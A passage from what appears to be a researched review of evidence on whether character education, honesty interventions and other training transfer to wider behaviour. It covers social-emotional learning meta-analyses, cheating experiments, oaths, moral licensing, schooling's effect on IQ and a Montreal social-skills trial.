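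Positive Action is also unusually intensive, with more than 140 lessons a year, or at least 35 hours, up to sixth grade. But the schools in the federal evaluation used the same programme, so intensity does not explain why one team found benefits and the other did not. The pupils' own reports are also somewhat suspect, because after several hundred lessons on positive actions they may have learned which answers are expected.

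An independent trial in 56 primary schools in Zurich gives better evidence of lasting effects on behaviour. It tested PATHS, another of the seven programmes, which teaches children to recognise feelings and solve social problems. Just over two years after the programme began, the children in it were less aggressive and had fewer symptoms of attention disorder than the controls. Both outcomes are a long way from what the lessons taught. Blueprints, a registry of prevention programmes, has reviewed 19 studies of PATHS and accepts only this one.

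### Social and emotional learning

Many of these programmes also belong to a larger category called social and emotional learning, which covers skills such as empathy, listening, managing anger and setting goals. There is far more evidence on this larger category. The most influential review, *The impact of enhancing students' social and emotional learning* (Joseph Durlak and colleagues, 2011), covers 213 studies and more than 270,000 students. Its best-known finding is a gain of 11 percentile points in school achievement, or about 0.28 standard deviations.

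Christina Cipriano and colleagues updated the review in *The state of evidence for social and emotional learning* (2023), which covers 424 studies from 53 countries. *Understanding the Use of Social and Emotional Learning in Elementary Schools* gives their average effect as 0.194 at the end of the programme and 0.167 later. The effect might have declined faster if lessons had only taught pupils what to write on a questionnaire that week.

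More recent estimates are mostly smaller than Durlak's. The table compares effects on skills, which the lessons teach directly, with effects on behaviour and schoolwork. The second row comes from a newer meta-analysis that EdCentral summarises.

| Review | Social and emotional skills | Behaviour or relationships | School achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durlak and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.24 | about 0.28 |
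| EdCentral's summary | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Zhao and Sang | | | 0.08 |

Zhao and Sang (2025), in *The Effect of Social–Emotional Learning Programs*, pooled 22 studies with 24,510 pupils. An effect of 0.08 moves the middle pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, whereas advocates still cite a move to the 61st. Even these small averages are open to question. Education Next's *Do Universal SEL Programs Raise Test Scores?* criticises a recent review of achievement for combining very different programmes and tests, and for counting separate analyses of the same data as separate findings.

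In the meta-analysis that EdCentral summarises, randomised trials found smaller effects than studies without random assignment. *Promoting Holistic Student Development Through Universal School-Based Social-Emotional Learning in China* (Lin, Huang and Shi, 2026) reports an average effect of 0.56 across 52 Chinese studies, and 0.63 for social and emotional skills. Most of those studies were small and had no random assignment, and the researchers warn against expecting the same results in ordinary schools. By contrast, in a randomised trial of the revised version of Second Step, another of the seven federal programmes, teachers of 7,300 young children in 61 schools reported few overall effects after a year, and those were small.

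### How far the effects reach

The outcomes in these reviews range from close to the lesson to far from it. Knowing what "responsibility" means is closest, followed by describing oneself as responsible on a questionnaire. A teacher's rating of a pupil is further from the lesson, though the teacher often knows who had the programme and may have taught it. School records and observed conduct, such as whether pupils cheat when they get the chance, are further still.

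In Durlak's review, the effect falls by more than half between skills and relationships, from 0.57 to 0.24. In the newer review it falls by less than a fifth, from 0.17 to 0.14. The size of the drop therefore depends mainly on how far one trusts the large early effects on skills. In the published studies, behaviour appears to improve by between 0.1 and 0.25 standard deviations, but most of the evidence comes from ratings and questionnaires, and these estimates make no allowance for that.

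School records are less favourable. KQED's *Is Social-Emotional Learning Effective?* reports that Cipriano and colleagues found improvements in 9 of 12 kinds of outcome, but none in disciplinary incidents, even though behaviour was rated as improved. The ratings may have been too generous, or behaviour could have improved somewhat without a visible change in the records, because suspensions are rare and depend on the principal as well as the pupil.

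Questionnaires can produce an effect of the usual size almost by themselves. Suppose that pupils rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, and that four of the statements use phrases from the lessons, such as "I stop and think before I act." Pupils who had the lessons rate these four half a point higher and answer the other 16 exactly as the control pupils do. Their total is 2 points higher. If total scores have a standard deviation of 8, then

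g = (4 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.25

This is about the average that Brown and colleagues found, and it could occur without anyone behaving differently. Max Eden of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly objects in the KQED article that children who have learned to respond to certain phrases in certain ways will naturally do so on a survey. The objection does not apply to test scores, which also improved a little.

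Prosocial behaviour is perhaps the closest thing to a general moral outcome in this research. *Social and Emotional Learning Programs and Students' Prosocial Behavior* (2026) defines it as voluntary behaviour intended to benefit others. Researchers can measure it with questionnaires, teachers' ratings or observation.

### Mindfulness in British schools

A large British trial measured the effects of one kind of training, from the skill it taught to behaviour a year later. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, tested ten lessons in mindfulness, the practice of paying attention to one's thoughts, feelings and surroundings with curiosity and kindness. The rationale was that attention and self-control support mental health in general, so training them would have wide benefits. The argument for training working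 memory is similar.

The researchers randomly assigned schools to the mindfulness lessons or to their ordinary social and emotional teaching, so the control pupils were getting something fairly similar. The analysis covered 8,376 pupils aged about 11 to 14 in 84 schools. After a year, the effects were 0.005 on depression risk, 0.02 on social and emotional difficulties and 0.02 on well-being. The confidence intervals rule out a difference of 0.1 in either direction.

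The table shows average scores after a year. For conduct problems, a lower score is better.

| Outcome | Mindfulness lessons | Ordinary lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness skills, pupils' reports | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| Conduct problems, pupils' reports | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Conduct problems, teachers' reports | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Prosocial behaviour, pupils' reports | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Prosocial behaviour, teachers' reports | 7.6 | 7.5 |

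None of these differences is significant. The first row matters most because it shows that the lessons did not improve mindfulness. Right after the course, the trained pupils scored slightly lower on it than the controls, by about 0.07 standard deviations. They may have become better at noticing how often their minds wandered, which would lower their own ratings. If the lessons did not improve mindfulness, the trial is weak evidence about whether gains in mindfulness would transfer. It is still good evidence that these lessons, as schools taught them, do not help.

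The trained pupils did slightly worse on five of 28 secondary outcomes, including hyperactivity and panic, at one or both of the later tests. The researchers made nearly 60 comparisons in all, so about three would be significant by chance. They found six, all unfavourable, which is a reason for caution but not clear proof of harm.

### Can poor delivery explain the failures?

When a programme fails, its supporters often say that the schools taught it badly, and there is some evidence for this. Durlak and colleagues found that problems with delivery were associated with weaker results. Berkowitz, Bier and McCauley argue in *Effective Features and Practices that Support Character Development* (2016) that well-meaning teachers often choose relatively ineffective methods.

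But schools that deliver a programme well usually have better organisation, calmer classrooms and more experienced teachers, which help pupils anyway. Comparing good and bad delivery therefore tends to exaggerate how much delivery matters. In the federal evaluation, pupils did no better in schools that followed their programme more closely, although this bias should have made those schools look better. In the mindfulness trial, pupils attended nine of the ten lessons on average, and independent assessors judged that the teachers were competent and covered 83% of the curriculum.

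The more convincing explanation is that the programmes changed the lessons but little else. The federal evaluators found no increase in schoolwide strategies or in teachers' everyday efforts, such as setting an example of politeness or involving pupils in decisions. Linda McKay, a former adviser to the Education Department, took this as evidence that character education works only when it involves the whole school. The trial does not test that claim, because the schools did not adopt more schoolwide strategies.

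The British pupils hardly practised mindfulness outside class. They rated their home practice at 1.2 out of 5 just after the course and 0.8 a year later. A pupil who never uses a skill outside the lesson is unlikely to benefit from it there, however good the teaching. But character education is supposed to get pupils to use what they have learned when nobody is making them, so its supporters cannot treat the lack of practice as merely a problem of delivery.

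## Do honesty lessons reduce cheating, and does one dishonest act lead to others?

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May devised tests that tempted children to cheat and showed which of them did. They worked at Teachers College, Columbia University, where Thorndike taught. They tested about 11,000 children aged 8 to 16 and published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930.

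### Hidden tests

The children thought they were doing ordinary schoolwork, games and contests. Each test included a chance to cheat, lie or steal that looked safe.

| Situation | What the child could do | How the researchers could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Marking one's own test with an answer key | Change the answers | They had secretly copied the original answers |
| Marking small circles with eyes shut | Peep | The score was better than anyone manages without looking |
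| A test taken at home | Look things up or get help | The score was far above a supervised test of the same kind |
| An athletic contest without a judge | Report a better result | They had already seen the child's best effort |
| A puzzle box with a coin in it | Keep the coin | They could trace each box to a child |
| Questions about an earlier test | Deny having cheated | They already knew |

Dawson (1985), in *The Child Who Cheats*, reports that only 6% of schoolchildren never cheated, and concludes that children who don't cheat are abnormal. But the figure is compatible with children being honest most of the time, because a child who faces many temptations has many chances to give in. If every child cheated at random on 30% of occasions, about 6% would get through eight tests without cheating (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06).

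Hartshorne and May mainly wanted to know whether the same children cheated everywhere. Children who copied from the key on one classroom test usually did so on another, with a correlation of around 0.7. The average correlation between different kinds of test was only about 0.23. If half of all children cheated in class and half cheated at sports, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that about 62% of the classroom cheats also cheated at sports, compared with 38% of the children who were honest in class.

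Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations. They explained this with Thorndike's theory of identical elements. They also found that children who knew the right answers to moral questions behaved only slightly better than other children.

The children who belonged to organisations that claimed to build character cheated about as much as the rest. In one organisation, those who had been members longer and risen higher cheated more. Nobody assigned children to the organisations at random, so this doesn't show that membership did harm. An organisation that awards ranks may attract and promote competitive children, who have more reason to exaggerate their scores. But if membership had made children much more honest in general, the tests should have detected it.

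### Burton's reanalysis

In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton went back to the correlations, kept the more reliable tests, and looked for a general factor, a single tendency that would partly explain how children did on all of them. He found one that accounted for between 35% and 43% of the variation in scores. Many psychologists have read this as a correction of Hartshorne and May, although the two results are nearly the same fact. If *n* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the largest common factor accounts for

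share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With six tests and a correlation of 0.23, Burton's factor accounts for 2.15 ÷ 6, or 36%, of the variation in scores. Six unrelated tests would give 17%. So the factor is real but modest, and most of the variation in any one test comes from something else.

A weak tendency still matters over many occasions. By the usual formula for combining tests, a child's total over ten tests would correlate at about 0.75 with the total over ten others, even though single tests correlate at only 0.23. Parents and teachers see a child on hundreds of occasions, which may be why they feel sure that some children are more honest than others. But Hartshorne and May were right that one act of cheating is weak evidence of how a child will behave elsewhere.

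The general factor may not be honesty. Maller, who had worked on the inquiry, applied Spearman's statistical test for a common factor to its measures of character, and thought the factor was a readiness to give up a small gain now for a larger one later. Cleverer children also cheated less, perhaps because they had less need to.

Even a strong general factor of honesty wouldn't show that lessons can raise it. People also differ in general intelligence, and training one mental skill has seldom raised it. To find out whether lessons can make people more honest, researchers would have to teach people honesty and then give them an opportunity to cheat.

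### Moral stories

In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) tested 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child sat facing away from a toy and had to guess what it was from its sound. The experimenter put out a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to look, and left the room for a minute. About three-quarters of the children peeked.

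The experimenter came back, covered the toy and read the child a story. Some children heard *Pinocchio* or *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which the main character suffers for lying. Others heard a story in which George Washington's father praised him for admitting that he had cut down a cherry tree, and a control group heard *The Tortoise and the Hare*. Then the experimenter asked whether the child had peeked.

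Only the Washington story made children who had peeked significantly more likely to admit it. The odds of confessing were about three times as high as after the control story. If 30% confessed after the control story, for example, about 57% would confess after the Washington story. Lee and colleagues then tested a version in which George lies and his father takes away his axe, and found no significant effect. They concluded that stories work when they show honesty as a good choice.

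That conclusion goes a bit beyond the results. Lee and colleagues compared each story with the control story, and finding a significant effect for one story but not for another doesn't establish that their effects differ. The instructions also differed. The experimenter asked children who heard about George Washington to be like him, and asked those who heard about Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf *not* to be like those characters. Part of the effect could come from having an example to follow.

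The children had also peeked before they heard any story, so the experiment measured confession and couldn't have detected a reduction in cheating. The person who read the story asked the question straight afterwards, which makes this near transfer by almost any standard. According to McGill University's *Stories that motivate children to be honest*, the researchers say more work is needed on whether stories affect behaviour in the long term.

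### Commandments and signatures

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published the best-known experiment of this kind with adults. They thought that people cheat a little when they can do so and still think of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder makes this harder. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Students tried to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. They then searched a series of grids for pairs of numbers that added up to 10, and two students chosen by lot would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving.

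Some students tore out the page of grids and kept it, so nobody could check what they reported. Those who had listed books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. Among students whose work the researchers could check, the averages were 3.06 for those who had listed books and 3.12 for those who had listed commandments. Listing the commandments appeared to have eliminated cheating.

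Verschuere and colleagues had 25 laboratories repeat the experiment, using a plan that the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis of 4,674 students at 19 laboratories, those who had listed the commandments claimed 0.11 *more* grids than those who had listed books. The confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which excludes a difference close to the original 1.45.

A second famous idea was to have people sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. A 2012 paper reported that this reduced cheating in two laboratory experiments, and that customers of a car insurer who signed first declared more miles driven. Governments tried the idea on their own forms.

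This finding has failed to replicate. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) ran six studies with 5,794 people and found no effect in any of them. The team included all five people who wrote the 2012 paper. One of the six studies repeated the first of the original experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101, and the effect fell from about one standard deviation to 0.04.

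Kristal and colleagues also found that, before anyone signed anything, customers in one group of the insurance experiment had driven on average about 15,300 miles more than those in the other. With more than 13,000 customers, random assignment would typically produce a gap of under 900 miles. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, then published evidence of fraud in that experiment, most of which a group of anonymous researchers had uncovered. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*, the journal's retraction notice for the 2012 paper is dated 13 September 2021. None of the paper's results should count as evidence about honesty.

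### Honesty oaths

Oaths have done better. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. People earned money in a sorting task and then reported their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they reported would be taken as tax and given to the Red Cross. The researchers knew the true income. The table shows a few of the oaths.

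| Oath | Share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in this study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| To give honest information about income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| As the basic oath, adding that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| As the basic oath, adding "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| As the basic oath, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

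Ten of the 21 oaths had a significant effect. The best one cut the tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%, though some of that reduction is probably luck, since it was the largest of 21. None of the longer oaths was significantly better than the basic one after correction for the number of comparisons.

The average effect of all the oaths was 0.09 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis of oaths and pledges found 0.27, or as little as 0.14 after correction for publication bias.

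The oath that named the exact task worked best. Oaths about being an honest person or earning trust did little, even on the task that came right after, although they apply to everything a person does. The ranking is uncertain, but it is what one would expect if a promise works mainly by covering the specific thing a person is about to do.

The timing of the oath also mattered. People who took it just before reporting their income reported 87.4% of it, compared with 85.0% for people who took it before the sorting task and 82.3% for people who took no oath. Having one short task in between removed nearly half of the benefit. Zickfeld and colleagues treat this difference as too small to matter because it falls below 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest effect they had decided to count, but the average effect of the oaths does too. They acknowledge that nobody knows how long the effect of an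 oath lasts, and their result suggests that it may not last long.

All of these experiments are near transfer on almost every one of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, since the prompt and the test share the same session, setting and purpose. They show that a suitable prompt can sometimes make people more honest for a few minutes. None of them tested the promise of character programmes, which is that a child will be honest in a shop next year.

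### Courses on plagiarism and ethics

Many universities now require new students to take a course in academic integrity. The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob ran one of the few good trials of this kind of teaching. They randomly chose half of a group of courses at a selective American college, and students in those courses had to complete an online tutorial about plagiarism before handing in their essays. Dee and Jacob then checked more than 1,200 essays with plagiarism software. The tutorial substantially reduced plagiarism, most of all among students with lower admission test scores.

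The students who took the tutorial knew more about what counts as plagiarism, but they didn't think they were more likely to get caught. Dee and Jacob concluded that much of the plagiarism had come from ignorance. If so, the tutorial taught the skill of using sources correctly, and there is no reason to expect the same students to become more honest about their expenses. The result is still good for universities, which mainly want students to stop plagiarising.

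Ethics courses aim at dispositions more directly, but few researchers have checked what students do afterwards. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) discusses two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to student charities. Together they suggested no effect, but four studies are too few to be sure. Schwitzgebel had also found that professors of ethics behave no better than other professors on a wide range of measures. For instance, philosophers were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

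This led Schwitzgebel to expect no effect from an experiment that did find one. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, with an optional video. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students, who didn't know that anyone would look at the receipts.

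| Purchases of $4.99 or more | Contained meat before | Contained meat after |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Discussed charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |

A drop of six percentage points is large for one class, and it was measured from students' actual behavior rather than a questionnaire. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* quotes the researchers as finding no sign that students went back to eating more meat during the two months of monitoring. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, later reported a similar result with another 730 students.

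The comparison of purchases treats each purchase as independent, although a typical student made 26, and this makes the result look more certain than it is. Every student also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10% of those who used it bought something vegetarian. But only a third of the students used the voucher, and the confidence interval for the difference goes up to about six percentage points, so this test could easily have missed an effect as large as the one found in the purchases.

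It is also unclear whether the argument changed anyone's mind. The teaching assistants had chosen which topic to teach, and all who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. In one assistant's classes, 59% of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, compared with 27% in another's, which was about the same as among students who had discussed charity. Some students may have been following the example of a teacher they liked.

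The most useful evidence on transfer comes from a questionnaire that students answered about a week later. The two groups gave similar answers about casual sex and illegal music downloads. The students who had discussed charity were, if anything, slightly less inclined to give up luxuries than those who had discussed meat. So an hour of moral argument changed how students acted on the topic they had discussed, but there was no sign of a more general change in their opinions.

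Honesty may be harder to teach than avoiding meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues studied meat-eating partly because the choice is obvious and comes up every day. A student who has decided to avoid meat only has to read the menu, but one who has decided to be honest has to recognise each temptation and can usually think of an excuse.

### Does lying get easier?

The opposite worry is that dishonesty spreads by itself, with small thefts leading to serious crimes. The most direct experiment is reported in *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016). Participants saw a clear picture of a jar of coins and told a partner, who had a worse view, how much money it held. In one condition, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high, and they believed that the partner didn't know this.

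PBS NewsHour's *Telling a lie makes way for the brain to keep lying* (2016) reports that people exaggerated more and more over 60 rounds when they stood to gain. When only a partner gained, they lied by a steady amount. Brain scans showed that a signal in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as people kept lying for their own benefit. Garrett and colleagues suggest that lying feels bad at first but that the feeling wears off.

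People may also have lied more because they discovered that nothing happened to them when they lied. Someone who exaggerates by £1 and gets away with it has a reason to try £2, regardless of how the amygdala responds. The rounds in which only the partner gained don't rule this out, because people had less reason to test the limits there. Ariely co-wrote both this study and the retracted paper on signatures. The evidence of fraud concerns the insurance experiment, not this one, but a replication by an unconnected team would be useful.

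Even if the explanation is right, participants in the experiment were repeating the same lie about the same jar to the same partner. In *Liar, Liar*, Makin quotes Neil Garrett as saying that the mechanism "may well underlie other sorts of escalations", such as violence, but the experiment didn't test that.

A better-known claim is that one dishonest act affects unrelated ones. In 2010 Francesca Gino, Michael Norton and Ariely reported that people who wore sunglasses they believed were counterfeit cheated more on an arithmetic task. If true, this would be far transfer of dishonesty. But Gino and Ariely also co-wrote the retracted paper, so it seems best to give the result no weight until someone else confirms it.

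### Moral licensing

Other psychologists think that one act can make its opposite more likely. According to the theory of moral licensing, people feel that a good act gives them credit that excuses a bad one. In the experiment that started this research, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave some people a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements. These people were then more willing to say that a man would suit a certain job better than a woman.

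Strong moral licensing would be a problem for character education, because a child who has just done a good deed for a school project might then feel free to cheat. A meta-analysis of 91 studies by Irene Blanken and colleagues (2015) put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected the same evidence for publication bias and got estimates ranging from 0.18 down to slightly below zero.

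Some individual experiments have also failed to replicate. In one well-known study, people who wrote flatteringly about themselves gave less to charity, but Blanken and colleagues did not find this effect in three attempts. Another study reported that people who bought environmentally friendly products were then more likely to cheat and steal. Jan Urban and colleagues tried three times to reproduce this and found that such purchases made no difference to cheating. A small licensing effect may exist in some situations, but the evidence for it is poor.

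Dishonesty might also prompt people to do good. Uri Gneezy, Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász reported in 2014 that people who had just gained money by deceiving someone were more likely to give some of it to charity. This fits the idea that guilt makes people want to make up for what they did, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that a single lie makes all of a person's later behavior worse.

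### Learning what sort of person one is

Self-perception theory predicts that people will act consistently. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s and 1970s that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as an observer would. If a clerk takes £5 from the till because her manager threatened to sack her otherwise, she can blame the manager. If nobody pressured her, the simplest explanation is that she is the kind of person who takes money, and she may then act that way elsewhere too.

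This would be a route to far transfer, because the two situations only need to fit the same description of oneself, even if they look different. In a study by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966), researchers asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front gardens. About 17% of those with no earlier contact agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Almost half of those who had only signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed, although that was a different act for a different cause. Freedman and Fraser suggested that these people had come to see themselves as the sort who help.

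The groups had only about 25 people each, and later reviews of this technique found much smaller effects on average. Agreeing to a polite stranger's request is also very different from being honest.

Mark Lepper (1973) told children not to play with an attractive toy, threatening some of them mildly and others severely, and the children obeyed. About three weeks later, a different adult gave them a game in which they could win a prize by faking their score. Those who had obeyed the mild threat cheated less than those who had obeyed the severe one. Lepper thought that children who resist temptation without much pressure conclude that they are good, while children under a severe threat conclude only that the threat was frightening.

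Lepper's experiment is old and needs repeating with many more children. But it is one of very few that tested honesty weeks later, in a new situation and with a new adult, as a test of far transfer requires. It also suggests that honesty lessons might fail when pupils behave well only because the teacher is watching.

### The limits of the evidence

The old correlations give a rough idea of how far ordinary dishonesty spreads. Single tests are unreliable, and this lowers the correlation between them. If the figure of 0.7 for two tests of the same kind is a fair measure of reliability, the corrected correlation between different kinds of cheating is

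0.23 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.33

So cheating in one setting would account for about 11% of the differences in cheating between children in another (0.33² ≈ 0.11). That 11% includes any effect of one act on the next, along with the effects of upbringing, temperament, ability and anything else that affects cheating in both settings. If cheating in class regularly led children to cheat everywhere, the correlation should be much higher. A small effect is still possible, or a larger one in a few children.

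Researchers have mostly shown that encouraging good behavior and acting dishonestly each affect closely related behavior. An oath about income improves reports of income, a class about meat changes what students buy for lunch, and lying about a jar of coins leads to more lying about the jar. The hints of wider effects come from small experiments that nobody has repeated on an adequate scale.

But the experiments on dishonesty all used small lies, small sums and a session or two, so they don't show what intensive training in wrongdoing does to a person. An experiment that tested this would have ordinary people practise cheating customers or giving dangerous advice for weeks, then observe how they treated their friends. It will probably never be done, because no ethics committee would allow it. Studies of people who have spent years in criminal gangs or fraudulent companies can't replace it,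 because those people were not assigned to them at random, and many had reasons to join that would also affect how they behave elsewhere.

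## Which human interventions have had broad effects?

Some interventions have had effects well beyond what they taught, and the largest of these is schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They concluded that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the top of that range is a third of a standard deviation. By comparison, working memory training has almost no effect on tests other than memory tests.

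### A year of school

People with more schooling have higher IQs. This could be because schooling raises IQ or because clever children stay at school longer. Researchers have used three designs to separate the two explanations. The estimates in the table come from *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*.

| Design | Who is compared | IQ points per year |
|---|---|---|
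| School-entry date | Children born just before and just after the cut-off | 5.23 |
| Change in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who didn't | 2.06 |
| Earlier test scores | People with the same early score but different amounts of higher education | 1.20 |

Suppose children must turn six by 31 August to start school that year. A child born on 31 August starts a year before one born on 1 September, despite being only a day older. Researchers test children born throughout the year. If scores rise by half a point with each month of age but jump by five points at the cut-off, the jump is the effect of a year of school. This design may give the largest estimate because young children learn most from a year at school, or because they have just learned to sit still and follow a tester's instructions.

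Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and different districts made the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes a study of over 100,000 Norwegian men who took an IQ test at 19 for military service. Each extra year of schooling raised IQ by an estimated 3.7 points. Many pupils would have stayed on without the law, so researchers divide the rise in average IQ by the rise in average schooling. For example, if a reform added 0.2 years to average schooling and 0.5 points to average IQ, the estimated gain would be 2.5 points per year of schooling.

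Comparing people with the same early score is the weakest design, because a single test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose future university students start with true IQs 12 points above everyone else's, and luck accounts for 20% of the variation in early scores within each group. Matching people on those scores would leave 20% of the gap, or 2.4 points. Over a three-year degree, this would look like a gain of 0.8 points a year even if university had no effect on IQ. *A formal model* raises this objection and finds a smaller effect after allowing for unreliable tests.

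The other two designs don't have this problem, so the case for an effect of basic schooling is strong. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* adds support, using genetic variants that are more common in people who stay at school longer to estimate a gain of about 2.4 points per year of schooling. That method assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through schooling, which is doubtful.

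### Higher scores without more general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence. If schooling raised general intelligence, scores should rise on every test, with the largest gains on the tests that depend on it most. Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested this prediction with 1,091 Scots born in 1936. Most of them had taken an intelligence test at 11, and the group took ten tests at about 70.

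The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, schooling affected the ten tests only through general intelligence. In the second, it also affected some tests directly, and in the third it had only direct effects. All three fitted well, but the third fitted best. Longer schooling was linked to higher scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on remembering stories. It had no direct link with the other three, which all involved holding items in mind, such as repeating digits backwards.

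The two findings fit together because an IQ score is a total. Suppose a year of school raises seven of ten tests by 0.1 standard deviations each and leaves three unchanged, and that the tests correlate at 0.4 on average. The total rises by 0.7, and its standard deviation is √(10 + 90 × 0.4) ≈ 6.8, so

gain = 0.7 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations, or about 1.5 IQ points

A pupil can therefore gain IQ points without any change in general intelligence.

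Ritchie and colleagues conclude that schooling does not transfer far. But one of the seven tests asks people to complete abstract patterns, which schools hardly teach. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling could raise scores on such a test because knowledge may give people better strategies for reasoning, and because school also teaches them how to take tests. The Scottish study is also observational and has only one early test to adjust for. Its two rounds of testing were nearly 60 years apart, so a general benefit could have faded before the second round.

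School also takes far longer than any training programme. If a school year has 1,000 hours of lessons and adds five IQ points, then at that rate twenty hours would add a tenth of a point. No trial could detect a gain that small, so the success of schooling is no reason to expect much from a short course.

### Personality after therapy

In 2017, Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies of therapy and other clinical treatments that had measured personality. Traits changed by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, according to *Personality Change Through Arts Education*. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* reports that the studies covered 24 weeks on average and that most of the change came in the first few weeks. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low, changed most, followed by extraversion.

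The 0.37 figure isn't directly comparable with the effects of training programmes. It appears to divide the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes, which is usually smaller than the standard deviation of their scores. If scores before and after therapy correlate at 0.7, dividing by the standard deviation of scores instead gives 0.37 × √(2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.29. Most of the studies also had no random assignment. People tend to seek therapy when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved without it.

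Self-reports are also a problem, because a questionnaire on neuroticism asks how often a person worries, and patients whose depression has lifted will answer differently even if they are still prone to it. In a sense the therapist has also treated the trait directly. *Personality Change following Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Severe Health Anxiety* describes a therapy that reduced anxiety-related traits but did not significantly change extraversion or aggression, which were fairly normal to begin with and so needed little correction. *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* (Hengartner, von Wyl and colleagues, 2020) reports that 47 patients changed modestly in neuroticism, extraversion and openness, and hardly at all in agreeableness or conscientiousness.

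More recent programmes let people choose a trait to change. Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024), in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, studied 679 people who used a three-month digital programme to become more emotionally stable, conscientious or extraverted. The participants rated themselves every week, and someone who has spent three months trying to become more outgoing may well want to report success. Measures of what people did would be much stronger evidence of deliberate change. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* reports similar changes in older and younger adults, but does not establish which parts of the programme caused them.

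### Disruptive boys in Montreal

In 1984, kindergarten teachers in poor areas of Montreal rated their male pupils' behaviour. Researchers randomly assigned 69 of the 250 most disruptive boys to a programme and the other 181 to a control group. Algan, Beasley and colleagues (2022) used tax records to follow them to age 39 in *The Impact of Childhood Social Skills*.

The boys had 19 sessions of 45 minutes between the ages of seven and nine, in small groups made up mostly of well-behaved classmates. They practised inviting another child to play, responding to teasing and calming down. In one session, the leader pretended to be the first player caught in a game of tag. He noticed his clenched fists, counted to ten and praised himself. The boys then acted out similar scenes set at home and at school, and had to use the skill before the next meeting. Parents and teachers were asked by letter to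 praise the boys when they did.

Between the ages of 10 and 13, the trained boys scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than the controls on attention, trust and control of aggression. The programme did not measurably affect altruism, self-esteem or verbal IQ. The table shows some of the later results.

| Outcome | Control | Trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had repeated a grade by 17 | 77% | 62% | 0.03 |
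| Finished secondary school | 31% | 45% | 0.05 |
| Crimes on record by 24, per person | 2.15 | 1.13 | 0.17 |
| Years with earnings, ages 20–39 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 0.03 |
| Average yearly earnings | C$28,752 | C$34,459 | 0.08 |
| Ever married | 18% | 32% | 0.01 |

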